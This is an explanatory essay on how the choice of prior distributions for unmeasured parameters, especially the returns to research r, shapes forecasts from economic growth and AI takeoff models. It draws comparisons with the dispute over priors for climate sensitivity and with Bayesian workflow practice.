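# Priors for unmeasured parameters in economic growth and AI takeoff models

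## Growth and takeoff models and the parameters nobody has measured

An economic growth model is a system of equations that computes how output, capital and technology change over time. An AI takeoff model computes how quickly AI systems improve once they do much of the research that improves them. Both contain parameters, constants that set how strongly one quantity responds to another. Economists have measured some of these reasonably well, such as the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Others remain unmeasured because companies keep the data private, published estimates conflict, or the parameter describes a situation that has not happened yet.

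The model won't run without a value for every parameter, so its builder has to specify, before seeing any data, how believable each possible value is. Statisticians call this probability distribution a prior. A builder who knows little about a parameter can use a wide prior, which spreads probability over a large range of values. Whether this seemingly modest choice is a sound default depends on how the model's equations transform it.

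### What the models compute

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from a simple growth model in which output equals technology A times capital K raised to a power α. In today's economy, labour limits growth because investment can't produce more people. If AI systems can do people's work, investment buys labour too, and K covers both machines and AI workers. More output then pays for more K and more research, which raise output again. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth keeps accelerating if α plus the returns to research is greater than one. They take returns of about 0.32 for the US economy from earlier work by Bloom and colleagues, so growth keeps accelerating for any α above 0.68. The model produces a path of output over time, which they use to ask whether growth passes 30% a year, their definition of explosive growth.

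Takeoff models are usually built to answer a narrower question. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson hold computing hardware constant, take humans out of the research, and ask whether AI progress would still speed up by itself. They call that outcome a software intelligence explosion. Their model produces a sequence of doubling times, each the time AI software takes to become twice as good as before.

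Some models cover both economic growth and AI takeoff. In *GATE* (2025), built by the research group Epoch AI, investment in chips and research increases "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software). More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks, which raises world output, and part of that output is reinvested in chips and research. The user sets more than thirty parameters, and the model calculates paths for output, consumption, investment and automation.

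### The idea-production law

One equation sits inside all of these. It goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. In the notation used from here on:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software it is usually efficiency, meaning how little computing power the software needs for a given result. R is research effort, and the left-hand side is the rate at which A rises.

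The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers speed up progress at any one moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way (economists call this "stepping on toes").

The exponent β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β). If β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a team of constant size produces. If β = 0, that team's growth rate stays constant, and if β is negative, ideas get easier to find.

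The scale factor δ sets the pace and absorbs the units. Modellers rarely estimate it separately. In *GATE*, Epoch AI picks λ and β, takes today's growth rate of software efficiency as 70% a year, and solves for δ. Any error in the two exponents therefore also causes an error in δ.

The analysis below relies mostly on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. On a balanced growth path, research effort R and technology A each grow at a constant rate, and λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. So r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is also the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The US figure of 0.32 means that doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by about a quarter.

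Papers use different notation for the law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

| Here | Erdil and colleagues | Erdil and Besiroglu | *GATE* | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | λ | λ | λ, one each for hardware and software | elasticity of dA/dt to R |
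| β | β | φ | φ, one each for hardware and software | 1 minus the elasticity of dA/dt to A |
| δ | θ | left as a proportionality | θ, one each for hardware and software | no separate symbol |
| R | I (research inputs) | I (research inputs) | I (spending in dollars) | R |

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to technology, R = cA for some constant c. Put that into the law and the growth rate of A becomes

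δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows. When β is positive, λ > β is equivalent to r > 1. At r = 1, technology grows exponentially.

Forethought illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months there are two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18. Two researchers take 3 months to write the 6 papers, and four take 4.5 months to write the 18. Progress slows because the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows. Now suppose the second doubling needs only 3 papers, and each later one needs 1.5 times as many as the last. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, so infinitely many doublings take 8 months in total. Tripling the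 papers each time corresponds to r of about 0.63 in the long run, and multiplying them by 1.5 corresponds to about 1.7.

Software would not become infinitely good in month eight, because at some physical limit more research yields nothing and r falls to zero. The threshold determines only whether progress initially speeds up or slows down.

The ratio r = λ/β doesn't by itself determine how quickly software progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the pace also depends on the size of the exponents. With λ = 1 and r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, even though progress is slowing. With λ = 0.4 and the same r, each doubling takes only 13% longer. A prior on r alone therefore leaves much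 of the forecast uncertain.

R = cA is also a strong assumption, since software that is twice as efficient need not do twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues relax it by multiplying r by two more elasticities, which measure how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities and how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of all three is greater than one. If research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, the two added elasticities multiply to one and the condition is again r > 1.

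### The production function and σ

Researchers are not the only input to research. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and a factory needs machines as well as workers. A production function turns the amounts of several inputs into an amount of output. The usual choice here is the constant-elasticity form, which for inputs X and Z is

Y = [a X^ρ + (1−a) Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

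where a is the weight on X. The elasticity of substitution σ says how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose X grows without limit while Z stays put. If σ is above one, output grows without limit too. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, the X term shrinks towards zero, and output levels off at a ceiling that Z sets. Then Z is a bottleneck. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the Cobb–Douglas function, X^a Z^(1−a), which has no ceiling either.

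The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. Epoch AI gives an example in *GATE* in which labour is spread evenly over all tasks and AI then supplies unlimited labour for a third of them. With ρ = −0.5 (σ of 0.67), output rises to 2.25 times its original level and stops there. I repeated the calculation at the two ends of the range that users of the model can choose from. Output rises to 7.6 times its original level at ρ = −0.2 (σ of 0.83), but by only 8% at ρ = −5 (σ of 0.17).

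In a takeoff model, X would be the thinking that AI researchers do and Z would be the computing power for experiments. A low σ can stall the feedback loop even when r is well above one. Existing estimates of σ for AI research conflict.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics combines a prior with data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the parameter. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each value, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each value given the data.

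In an invented example, r can only be 0.7, in which case AI progress slows, or 1.4, in which case it accelerates. A modeller gives each value a prior probability of 50%. A study of past research then finds fast progress, a result that would occur 60% of the time if r is 1.4 and 20% of the time if r is 0.7. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the posterior probability that r = 1.4 is 0.30/0.40, or 75%.

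A second modeller assigns a prior of 10% to r = 1.4. The same study gives 0.06 against 0.18, and a posterior of 25%. Both modellers calculated correctly but still disagree about whether acceleration is likely. More studies of the same quality would make their estimates converge.

If no study exists, or if a study's result is equally probable under both values, the likelihood is the same for each and cancels out, so the posterior equals the prior. This is more or less the situation with an unmeasured parameter, where the posterior is the prior the modeller chose.

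### Four kinds of unmeasured parameter

Cunningham and colleagues provide the most useful inventory of unmeasured parameters for AI. In September 2026, they listed the existing evidence for each parameter in their model and the data they would like AI companies to publish. The gaps they identify, together with those in the other models, fall into four kinds.

#### No data at all

The inventory lists "No data available" for the share of research spending that goes to inference compute. Inference compute here means the computing power that runs finished AI models as automated researchers. The share matters because Cunningham and colleagues compute the growth of research effort as an average of the growth of its inputs (human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute), weighted by what companies spend on each.

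The only clue is OpenAI's July 2026 report that the fraction of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the fraction can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start. It could now be 0.5% or 50%, and it covers only compute at one company, not total research spending.

A rough sum shows what hangs on it. Say inference compute for research keeps growing 100-fold every six months while researchers, experimental compute and software efficiency all triple each year. If inference takes 1% of spending, r comes out at 0.93. If it takes 10%, r comes out at 0.58. (A surge like that would break the balanced growth path that the formula relies on, so these figures only show how sensitive the answer is.)

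The same inventory has no direct estimate of how the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency changes as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues guess that it barely changes, because measured capabilities have risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. Applying this pattern to algorithms assumes that algorithmic improvements help equally at every scale of compute. That assumption may well be wrong, since work they cite by Gundlach and colleagues found faster algorithmic progress at large scale than at small.

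#### Estimates that contradict each other

Economists have estimated the idea-production law many times. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates earlier estimates of the exponent on existing technology, 1−β, which range from 0.02 to 1.44, so β ranges from 0.98 down to −0.44. If β is 0.98, a research team of constant size sees its growth rate roughly halve whenever technology doubles. If β is −0.44, ideas get easier to find as technology advances, and technology would accelerate forever with the same number of researchers and no AI. Differences between datasets explain only part of this range, since Porter and Stern's study of OECD countries alone has estimates of 1−β from 0.02 to 1.19, depending on the specification.

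The growth of AI's algorithmic efficiency is hardly better measured. For pretraining (the long first phase of training a model), Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3 times a year, 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest scale. For the whole training process, they list 3.5 times and 10 times a year. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, so the modeller has to decide which one belongs in the equation. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate implies r of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1, with the threshold well inside that range.

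Even basic quantities like national productivity can be in dispute. Erdil and colleagues compare two sources on China after 1978. In one, productivity grows by 3.6% a year, and in the other it is roughly flat, largely because the sources use different figures for Chinese output in 1978.

#### Measured only through a proxy

Some parameters have to be estimated from plentiful data on a related quantity. Nobody observes research effort (R), for example, so people count researchers. The computer vision estimate that Forethought relies on uses the number of researchers in the field and puts r at 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. That range assumes the headcount measures research effort accurately. If average researcher quality changed over the period, or if a different group of people did the work that mattered, the real uncertainty is wider. Erdil and colleagues point out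 that in a young field the choice between a narrow count (people at the frontier) and a broad one (everyone in the area) matters a lot, because narrow counts start small and grow much faster.

*GATE* derives its λ from an estimate of about 0.4 for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, which Epoch AI uses because its data were by far the best. In the model, λ must measure the response to dollars rather than to researchers, so Epoch AI multiplies the estimate by 0.35 and uses the result, 0.14, for both AI software and computer chips. Its β for software, 0.32, is the unconverted 0.4 divided by estimated returns of 1.25. As a result, r is 1.25 if R counts researchers and about 0.44 if it counts money.

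The available proxy for how research effort responds to better AI is people's own reports of their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers and roughly 4 times among staff at the AI company Anthropic, though they consider the latter figure very likely an overestimate. Even a correct figure would not give the model's parameter, because the surveys measure how much faster people work with AI than without it, while the model needs the extra research effort from one more unit of AI capability.

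#### Belonging to a regime that has left no record

Some parameters can't be measured from past data because they describe conditions that haven't occurred yet. The important one is r with hardware held constant. Every record of AI software progress comes from years in which computing power was growing fast. Forethought gives two reasons why r might be lower without that growth. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments than they were used to, and they would lose the easy discoveries that become available whenever computing reaches a new scale. But better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments often predict the results of large ones. After weighing these points, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimated range for r from roughly 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2. The direction of the change seems right, but its size is a judgement, and it moves the bottom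 of the range from the threshold to well below it.

The ceiling on software efficiency has even weaker support. Epoch AI calls this parameter "highly speculative" in *GATE* and estimates it with three rough arguments. A theoretical minimum for image recognition suggests that software could become ten billion times more efficient, and a comparison with the human brain suggests a trillion. Assuming that the progress since 2014 will repeat gives ten thousand. The model allows values from 50 to 100,000,000, which excludes the first two estimates.

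The response of GDP to AI capabilities is also partly unmeasured. Cunningham and colleagues report little direct evidence. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three. These results are some evidence about early adoption, but very little about an economy in which AI can do most jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even, warn against confidence in that figure partly because it requires "extrapolating economic models beyond their empirically validated domains".

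A parameter can be hard to measure for more than one reason, and r is hard to measure for at least three. It still helps to distinguish the reasons because they have different remedies. AI companies could disclose their inference spending at any time by publishing their accounts, but nothing they publish now would show what r would be without hardware growth.

### Fixing a value is also a prior

The choice between a prior and a single best guess matters little when data are plentiful, because the data then determine the parameters. The idea-production law has three parameters, and Erdil and colleagues show that estimating them takes at least four observations of A, and more if the noise is at all complicated. With fewer observations, they write, the equation yields nothing unless prior information constrains the parameters.

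Plugging in a best guess is one way of supplying that information, because a single value is a prior with all its probability on one point. This is the narrowest possible prior, and using it assumes the most knowledge of the parameter. In the invented example, fixing r at 0.7 gives r = 1.4 a prior probability of zero. Zero times any likelihood is still zero, so even a thousand studies showing rapid progress would not change it.

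Leaving something out of a model also expresses a prior belief about it. Epoch AI's *GATE* omits productivity growth from sources other than AI, which amounts to fixing it at zero. By default, it also sets the exponent on land and natural resources to zero, so they can't become a bottleneck unless the user changes the setting. These may be good simplifications, but they are easy to miss as priors because the paper gives no distribution for them.

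Cunningham and colleagues solve for the value of one elasticity at which their conclusion would change, so they don't have to guess it. This still requires single values for the others, including r = 1, which they get by assuming that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year.

The list of parameters in *GATE* gives a low value, a high value and a default for nearly everything, and a user can try all three. But the list doesn't show how probable the high value is compared with the default, so someone still has to assign probabilities across the range.

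## The case for wide priors, and why width depends on the scale

Modellers who have a range for a parameter, but no view about where in it the true value lies, usually make the range wide and spread the probability evenly across it, and there are good reasons to do so.

### Reasons to start wide

People tend to be overconfident in their estimates: when psychologists ask them for ranges that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten, the ranges contain it much less often. Growth modellers can easily make the same mistake. Epoch AI's three arguments about the ceiling on software efficiency led to estimates up to a hundred million times apart, so anyone who had thought of only one argument and drawn a narrow range around its estimate would have missed the other two. Widening the range helps correct for this overconfidence, though only crudely.

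Data can also correct a prior that is too wide more easily than one that is too narrow. A value with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, and a value with a tiny prior probability is almost as hard to recover. Suppose a modeller feels confident that r is about 0.7 and uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. A value of 1.4 is seven standard deviations out, and its prior density is about 44 billion times lower than that of 0.7. In the invented example above, a study that found fast progress favoured 1.4 over 0.7 by three to one. This modeller would need 23 such studies in a row before 1.4 became more probable than 0.7. With a uniform prior that covers both values, one such study would be enough. The uniform prior also gives some probability to values that are badly wrong, but decent data soon remove it.

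A wide prior is also supposed to keep the modeller's opinions out of the result. Porthiyas, Nussey and colleagues (2023) make this case in *A closer look at parameter identifiability* for models of tumour growth, which researchers often have to fit to short, noisy records. They recommend log-uniform priors as a default, arguing that a prior centred on earlier measurements would strongly bias the result whenever there were too few new data to overcome it.

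By keeping opinions out, a flat prior also avoids counting data twice. Modellers can't easily forget what they have read, and if last year's estimates shape the prior and the data behind them then enter the likelihood, the posterior comes out too narrow.

### The same range on three scales

A wide prior can keep opinions out of a model only if the prior itself contains none. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Forethought estimates that r will lie between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI systems do the research. Suppose a modeller knows only this range and wants the probability that r is greater than one, which would mean that progress speeds up. That probability depends on which quantity the modeller treats as uniformly distributed.

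| Prior is flat in | Share of the range where r > 1 | Probability that r > 1 | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | (3.6 − 1) / (3.6 − 0.4) = 2.6 / 3.2 | 81% | 2.0 |
| log r | (ln 3.6 − ln 1) / (ln 3.6 − ln 0.4) = 1.28 / 2.20 | 58% | 1.2 |
| 1/r | (1 − 0.278) / (2.5 − 0.278) = 0.722 / 2.222 | 33% | 0.72 |

In the bottom row, 1/r runs from 1/3.6 = 0.278 to 1/0.4 = 2.5, and r is above one when 1/r is below one.

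All of these priors cover the same range and use no other evidence. But under a prior flat in r, acceleration is four times as likely as a slowdown, while under a prior flat in 1/r, a slowdown is twice as likely as acceleration.

The answers differ because changing the scale stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others. The values from 0.4 to 0.8 take up an eighth of the range of r. They take up nearly a third of the range of log r, because they span a full doubling, and more than half of the range of 1/r, where they run from 2.5 down to 1.25. A prior that is flat in log r has a density over r proportional to 1/r, and one that is flat in 1/r has a density over r proportional to 1/r².

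A modeller could defend any of these scales. On a balanced growth path, technology grows r times as fast as research effort. If effort grows at a known rate, a prior that is flat in r is also flat in the growth rate of technology, which is what most people want to know. A flat prior on r is probably also what someone would choose by default.

The log scale suits r because r is a ratio, λ/β, and people who estimate a ratio are about as likely to guess twice the true value as half of it. The log scale also gives consistent answers for r and 1/r, since log(1/r) = −log r. Forethought uses log-uniform distributions and puts the probability of acceleration at about 60%, which follows from the range and the scale alone.

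Modellers can also reasonably set the prior on 1/r, which equals β/λ, the number of times cumulative research has to double for technology to double once. A modeller who fixes λ at 1 and puts a flat prior on β is using this scale, perhaps without noticing. The scale also handles values of β near zero better. With λ = 1, a β of 0.02 and a β of −0.02 describe almost the same world, but r jumps from 50 to −50. A supposedly wide prior on r that stops at 3.6 gives zero probability to every β below 0.28, including the negative values some economists estimated in the older literature.

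Setting priors on λ and β separately doesn't help. If each is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that r exceeds one is 50%, but it falls to 25% if β's range extends to 2. Narrowing the range for r helps only slowly. Even with Eth and Davidson's adjusted range of 0.5 to 2, the three scales give probabilities of 67%, 50% and 33% that r exceeds one.

Porthiyas and colleagues had the same problem with real data. One of their parameters is the carrying capacity, the size at which a tumour stops growing. Their data came from ten mice, which the experimenters had to put down once the tumours reached 1,500 cubic millimetres, so the data give little information about how large the tumours could have become. A uniform prior makes a capacity between 10,000 and 20,000 ten times as likely as one between 1,000 and 2,000, while a log-uniform prior makes them equally likely. The posterior had a fatter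 upper tail under the uniform prior. Porthiyas and colleagues prefer the log-uniform prior, but they acknowledge that this is their opinion, and the mouse data can't determine which prior is better.

### Rules that choose the scale

Statisticians have tried to avoid leaving the choice of scale to the modeller. *Objective Probabilistic Forecasts of Future Climate Based on Jeffreys' Prior* (2010) distinguishes subjective methods, which base the prior on intuition, from objective methods, which derive it from a rule.

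The best-known rule comes from the statistician and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the parameter changes:

p(r) ∝ √I(r), where I(r) = E[(d ln p(data | r) / dr)²]

E is the average over the data that the model would produce at that value of r. The rule is attractive because a modeller who applies it to r and one who applies it to 1/r assign the same probability to every statement about r. This removes the arbitrary choice of scale, but it requires a complete description of how the data arise.

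That description can change the answer completely. Suppose economists observe one balanced growth path and estimate r from it.

- If they know the growth of research effort exactly and measure the growth of technology with an error of constant size, the Fisher information is the same at every r. The Jeffreys prior is flat in r, and the probability that r exceeds one is 81%.
- If they know the growth of technology exactly and measure the growth of research effort with a constant error, the Jeffreys prior is flat in 1/r, and the probability is 33%.
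- If the error is a constant percentage of whichever growth rate they measure, the prior is flat in log r, and the probability is 58%.

So the rule leads back to the same three answers, and the amount of noise in a data series determines which one it gives. That may be reasonable for someone who wants to know what one dataset shows, but it's an odd basis for a belief about whether AI progress will accelerate, because a statistical office's more accurate count of researchers doesn't affect whether it will.

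The rule may give no answer for an unmeasured parameter. If the data would look the same whatever the value of r, the Fisher information is zero everywhere. The modeller could imagine an experiment that would measure r and use its likelihood, but choosing that experiment amounts to choosing the prior.

*On the method of likelihood-induced priors* (2019) defines a reference prior, a concept José Bernardo introduced in 1979, as one that maximises the information the data are expected to provide. This expected gain is the average distance between prior and posterior, so calculating it again requires a likelihood. In practice, statisticians do this calculation for an experiment repeated indefinitely, and with one parameter and well-behaved data they usually get the Jeffreys prior. With several parameters, they also have to rank them by importance, so a modeller interested mainly in r can get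 a different prior from one interested mainly in λ. If the experiment provides no information about r, every prior for r has an expected gain of zero, so the method can't choose between them.

Maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes championed, needs no likelihood in its basic form. The modeller lists some constraints, such as a range or a mean, and picks the most spread-out distribution that satisfies them. For a continuous parameter, "spread out" means maximising

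H = −∫ p(r) ln[p(r) / m(r)] dr

where m(r) is a base measure, the distribution that counts as perfectly even. If the range is the only constraint, the solution is simply p proportional to m. A modeller who takes m to be flat in r gets 81%, and one who takes it to be flat in log r gets 58%. Leaving m out of the formula is equivalent to making it flat in whatever variable the formula happens to use. Maximum entropy is useful when the constraints contain real knowledge, but here it just returns the scale the modeller put in.

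### Judging the prior together with the likelihood

In *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) doubt that any such rule can supply a good general default. They note that a prior comes before the data and so shouldn't depend on how the data arise, yet nearly every standard method for choosing one depends on the likelihood. They resolve this by arguing that priors and likelihoods are both approximations, and that the data determine which approximation errors matter.

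Their main example is a 2007 paper that claimed beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had girls 8 percentage points more often than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a uniform prior on the difference, there is a 99.2% chance that the effect is positive. But the proportion of girls at birth is very stable, at around 48.5%, and differences between groups such as older and younger mothers are about half a percentage point or less. A prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points gives a best estimate of 0.2 points, give or take 0.5, and reduces the chance of a positive effect to about 64%.

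The uniform prior fails here because it treats a difference of 8 points as no less believable than one of 0.2 points, and the data are too weak to correct that. Gelman and colleagues point out that a prior uniform on another reasonable scale would have given nearly the same answer, so the choice of scale isn't the cause. The same survey and uniform prior would have worked fine for a true difference of 5 points or more. So nobody can tell from the prior alone whether a uniform prior is harmless.

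Evidence also makes the choice of scale matter less for r. Forethought's estimate of r for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. If we treat this estimate as a likelihood that is normal in log r and combine it with each of the three flat priors between 0.4 and 3.6, the probability that r exceeds one becomes 91% for the prior flat in r, 84% for the log-uniform prior and 75% for the prior flat in 1/r. This one moderately informative study reduces the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities from nearly 50 percentage points to 16. But the whole gap returns if the modeller decides that research done while computing power was growing is not evidence about r with hardware held constant.

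Gelman and colleagues favour weakly informative priors, which exclude absurd values and are otherwise loose. They test such a prior by asking whether it could generate the kind of data people expect to see. Suppose research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Software efficiency then grows by a factor of 3^r a year, which is ninefold at r = 2. The chance of faster growth than that is 50% under the prior flat in r, 27% under the log-uniform prior and 10% under the prior flat in 1/r. The highest published estimate is tenfold a year and most are far lower, so the prior flat in r seems to put too much probability on growth above ninefold for the period those estimates cover.

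This test can lead a modeller to count the published estimates twice, first by trimming the prior to fit them and then by updating on them. The modeller can avoid this by trimming only what general knowledge rules out and leaving the rest to the likelihood. Deciding what general knowledge rules out takes judgement, and the boundary isn't sharp.

A bigger limitation for takeoff models is that weakly informative priors mostly control the extremes, while the threshold for acceleration, r = 1, is in the middle of the range. For example, a bell curve in log r with its median at r = 1 and 95% of its probability between r = 0.25 and r = 4 looks suitably modest, and it gives a 50% chance of acceleration. Moving the median to 1.2 with the same spread raises that chance to 60%. A weakly informative prior would have prevented the mistake about beautiful parents, but it can't establish whether r is above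 or below 1.

Checking parameters one at a time is also not enough. Gelman and colleagues warn that priors that look weak individually can be very informative together. If a model has 100 coefficients with independent standard normal priors, each is most likely to be near zero, but the square root of the sum of their squares is almost certain to be between 8 and 12. A modeller who thought most of the coefficients were negligible would have accidentally ruled that out by choosing these priors.

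### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have had this argument about equilibrium climate sensitivity, S, a parameter that behaves much like r. S is the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It is inversely proportional to the strength of the feedback that limits the warming, so a prior can be flat in S or flat in 1/S.

In *Constraining climate forecasts* (2005), David Frame and colleagues fitted a simple climate model to the twentieth century's warming and the heat taken up by the oceans. With a prior uniform in S, the upper end of their 5–95% range was 11.6°C. Lewis (2014) describes an earlier version of the calculation in *Paper justifying AR4's use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, a post on a blog critical of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In that version, the upper bound was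 less than half as high with a prior uniform in the observed quantities as with a prior uniform in S, and it was also low with a prior uniform in feedback strength. Frame and colleagues proposed making the prior uniform in whatever quantity the study is trying to estimate. They argued that readers expect to learn what a study shows about S given no previous knowledge of S.

The IPCC used this rule for S in its 2007 report. According to Lewis, restating one satellite-based estimate with a prior uniform in S raised its 95% upper bound from about 3.5°C to 14.2°C.

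The climate scientists Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* (2006), objected that these priors did not represent ignorance. A uniform prior from 0 to 20°C puts the probability of S above 6°C at 70% before any data are considered. If the range stops at 10°C, the probability is still 40%, and S is more than twice as likely to be outside the traditional range of 1.5–4.5°C as inside it. No climate scientist had argued for probabilities like these.

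The upper limit of the range also mattered a great deal. Annan and Hargreaves used satellite measurements that give a normal likelihood in 1/S. This likelihood is small but not zero at 1/S = 0, so it does not fall to zero as S grows. With no upper limit, a uniform prior in S therefore gives a meaningless posterior with infinite total probability. Limits of 10, 20 and 50°C avoid this problem but give very different upper bounds from the same data. The returns to research would have the same problem if the data gave a normal likelihood in β, because r goes to infinity as β approaches zero.

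Annan and Hargreaves also showed that the proposed rule of changing the prior to suit the question contradicts itself. Suppose someone measures a quantity X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. With a prior uniform in X, the probability that X is above 3 is 2.3%. With a prior uniform in X⁴, the probability that X⁴ is above 81, which is the same event, is 7.8%. Someone who followed the rule would pay 0.97 for a bet that returns 1 if X is below 3, and 0.07 for a bet that returns 1 if X⁴ is above 81. They would pay 1.04 in total and get back 1 whatever happened. A modeller who picks one scale and stays with it avoids this problem but still has to explain the choice.

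Annan and Hargreaves replaced the uniform prior with one from an expert survey that predated the satellite analysis. Combined with the satellite data, it gave a 5–95% range of 1.2–3.6°C for climate sensitivity. They then tried a prior with exaggerated tails, which put 15% of its probability above 6°C, and the range widened only to 1.3–4.2°C. To check that this prior hadn't ruled out high values, they updated it on hypothetical data indicating a sensitivity of about 9°C, and the range moved to 6.4–14.3°C. This is a good answer to the worry that data can't correct an informative prior, but it depends on having data as informative as the satellite data, and nobody has comparable data on r with hardware held constant.

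Frame commented under Annan's blog post *comment on frame et al* (2006) that a response was on its way. In the post, Annan had praised the 2005 paper for showing how strongly the prior can affect the result, so the two sides agreed on that point. In *Correction to: Constraining climate forecasts* (2014), Frame, Booth and colleagues fixed errors that Lewis had found in their likelihoods, which raised the upper bound under the uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5°C. They maintained that their central conclusion about the importance of prior assumptions still stood, but the correction doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency.

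Lewis rejected both the uniform prior and the expert prior in favour of a Jeffreys prior. He argued that a study should report what its own data show and that expert priors tend to perpetuate the existing consensus. In his reanalysis, the uniform prior gave a median estimate almost 50% higher than the Jeffreys prior did, and a 95% bound nearly three times as high. But at a sensitivity of 5°C his prior is less than a hundredth of its peak height, and he concedes that most climate scientists would call it ridiculous as a statement of belief. He responds that the prior isn't meant to state a belief, because its shape reflects how informative the data are at each value of S. That makes sense for reporting a single study, but Annan and Hargreaves were asking what people should believe given everything they know, which requires a prior that represents belief.

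Researchers also choose a prior when they don't mention one. In *Implicit priors*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) worked out the priors implicit in published estimates that researchers had calculated directly from observed quantities. Dividing an estimate of λ by an estimate of β, and reporting the spread of the results as probabilities for r, would involve an implicit prior in the same way.

The climate scientist Curry (2011), in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, thought that both sides expected too much of probability. Annan and Hargreaves had admitted that no prior can represent complete ignorance. Curry took this as a reason to consider methods that allow a range of probabilities, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives each claim a lower and an upper bound. Such methods would at least stop a modeller from presenting 58% as though it came from the evidence. But a modeller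 who knows only that r is between 0.4 and 3.6 would have to report that the probability of acceleration is between 0% and 100%. To give a narrower range, they would need a reason to favour some values of r over others.

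## How wide priors turn into a forecast

A takeoff forecast needs priors on several parameters besides r, and the equations that combine them are usually too complicated to solve by hand. Modellers therefore run the model many times with values drawn from the priors, and the resulting forecast can surprise even the person who chose the priors.

### Drawing, running and counting

Modelers usually turn priors into a forecast with the Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a value for each parameter from its prior, runs the model and records the outcome, such as the year in which AI can first do all cognitive work. It repeats this thousands of times with new draws. The share of runs that end in a given outcome estimates the probability of that outcome under the priors and the model.

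More runs make this estimate of what the priors imply more accurate. With 10,000 runs, an implied probability of 57% will almost always come out between 56% and 58%. But more runs don't reduce the uncertainty about which prior to use. The three flat priors on r in the previous section gave probabilities of acceleration about 25 points apart, and a million runs with each prior would estimate those probabilities more precisely without bringing them closer together.

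### Comparing the outcomes with what is known

Before any data are used, the recorded outcomes form the prior predictive distribution. A prior predictive check compares these outcomes with existing knowledge. The earlier comparison of priors on r with published growth estimates was a simple example. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends such checks because people can judge simulated data much more easily than the priors of a complicated model. For example, most people would notice a problem if a model predicted that software would become a million times more efficient every year, though few have an opinion about β.

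*Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan* (2020) uses similarly loose bounds in an epidemic model. Recovery should take between half a day and 30 days, and an early case should infect between one and ten other people.

*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) argues that the check avoids counting data twice because it uses simulations rather than observations. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) points out that this holds only if the dataset being analysed plays no part in setting the priors. Growth modellers will struggle to meet this condition, because there is only one history of the world economy and one short history of AI progress, and anyone who knows the field has already seen both.

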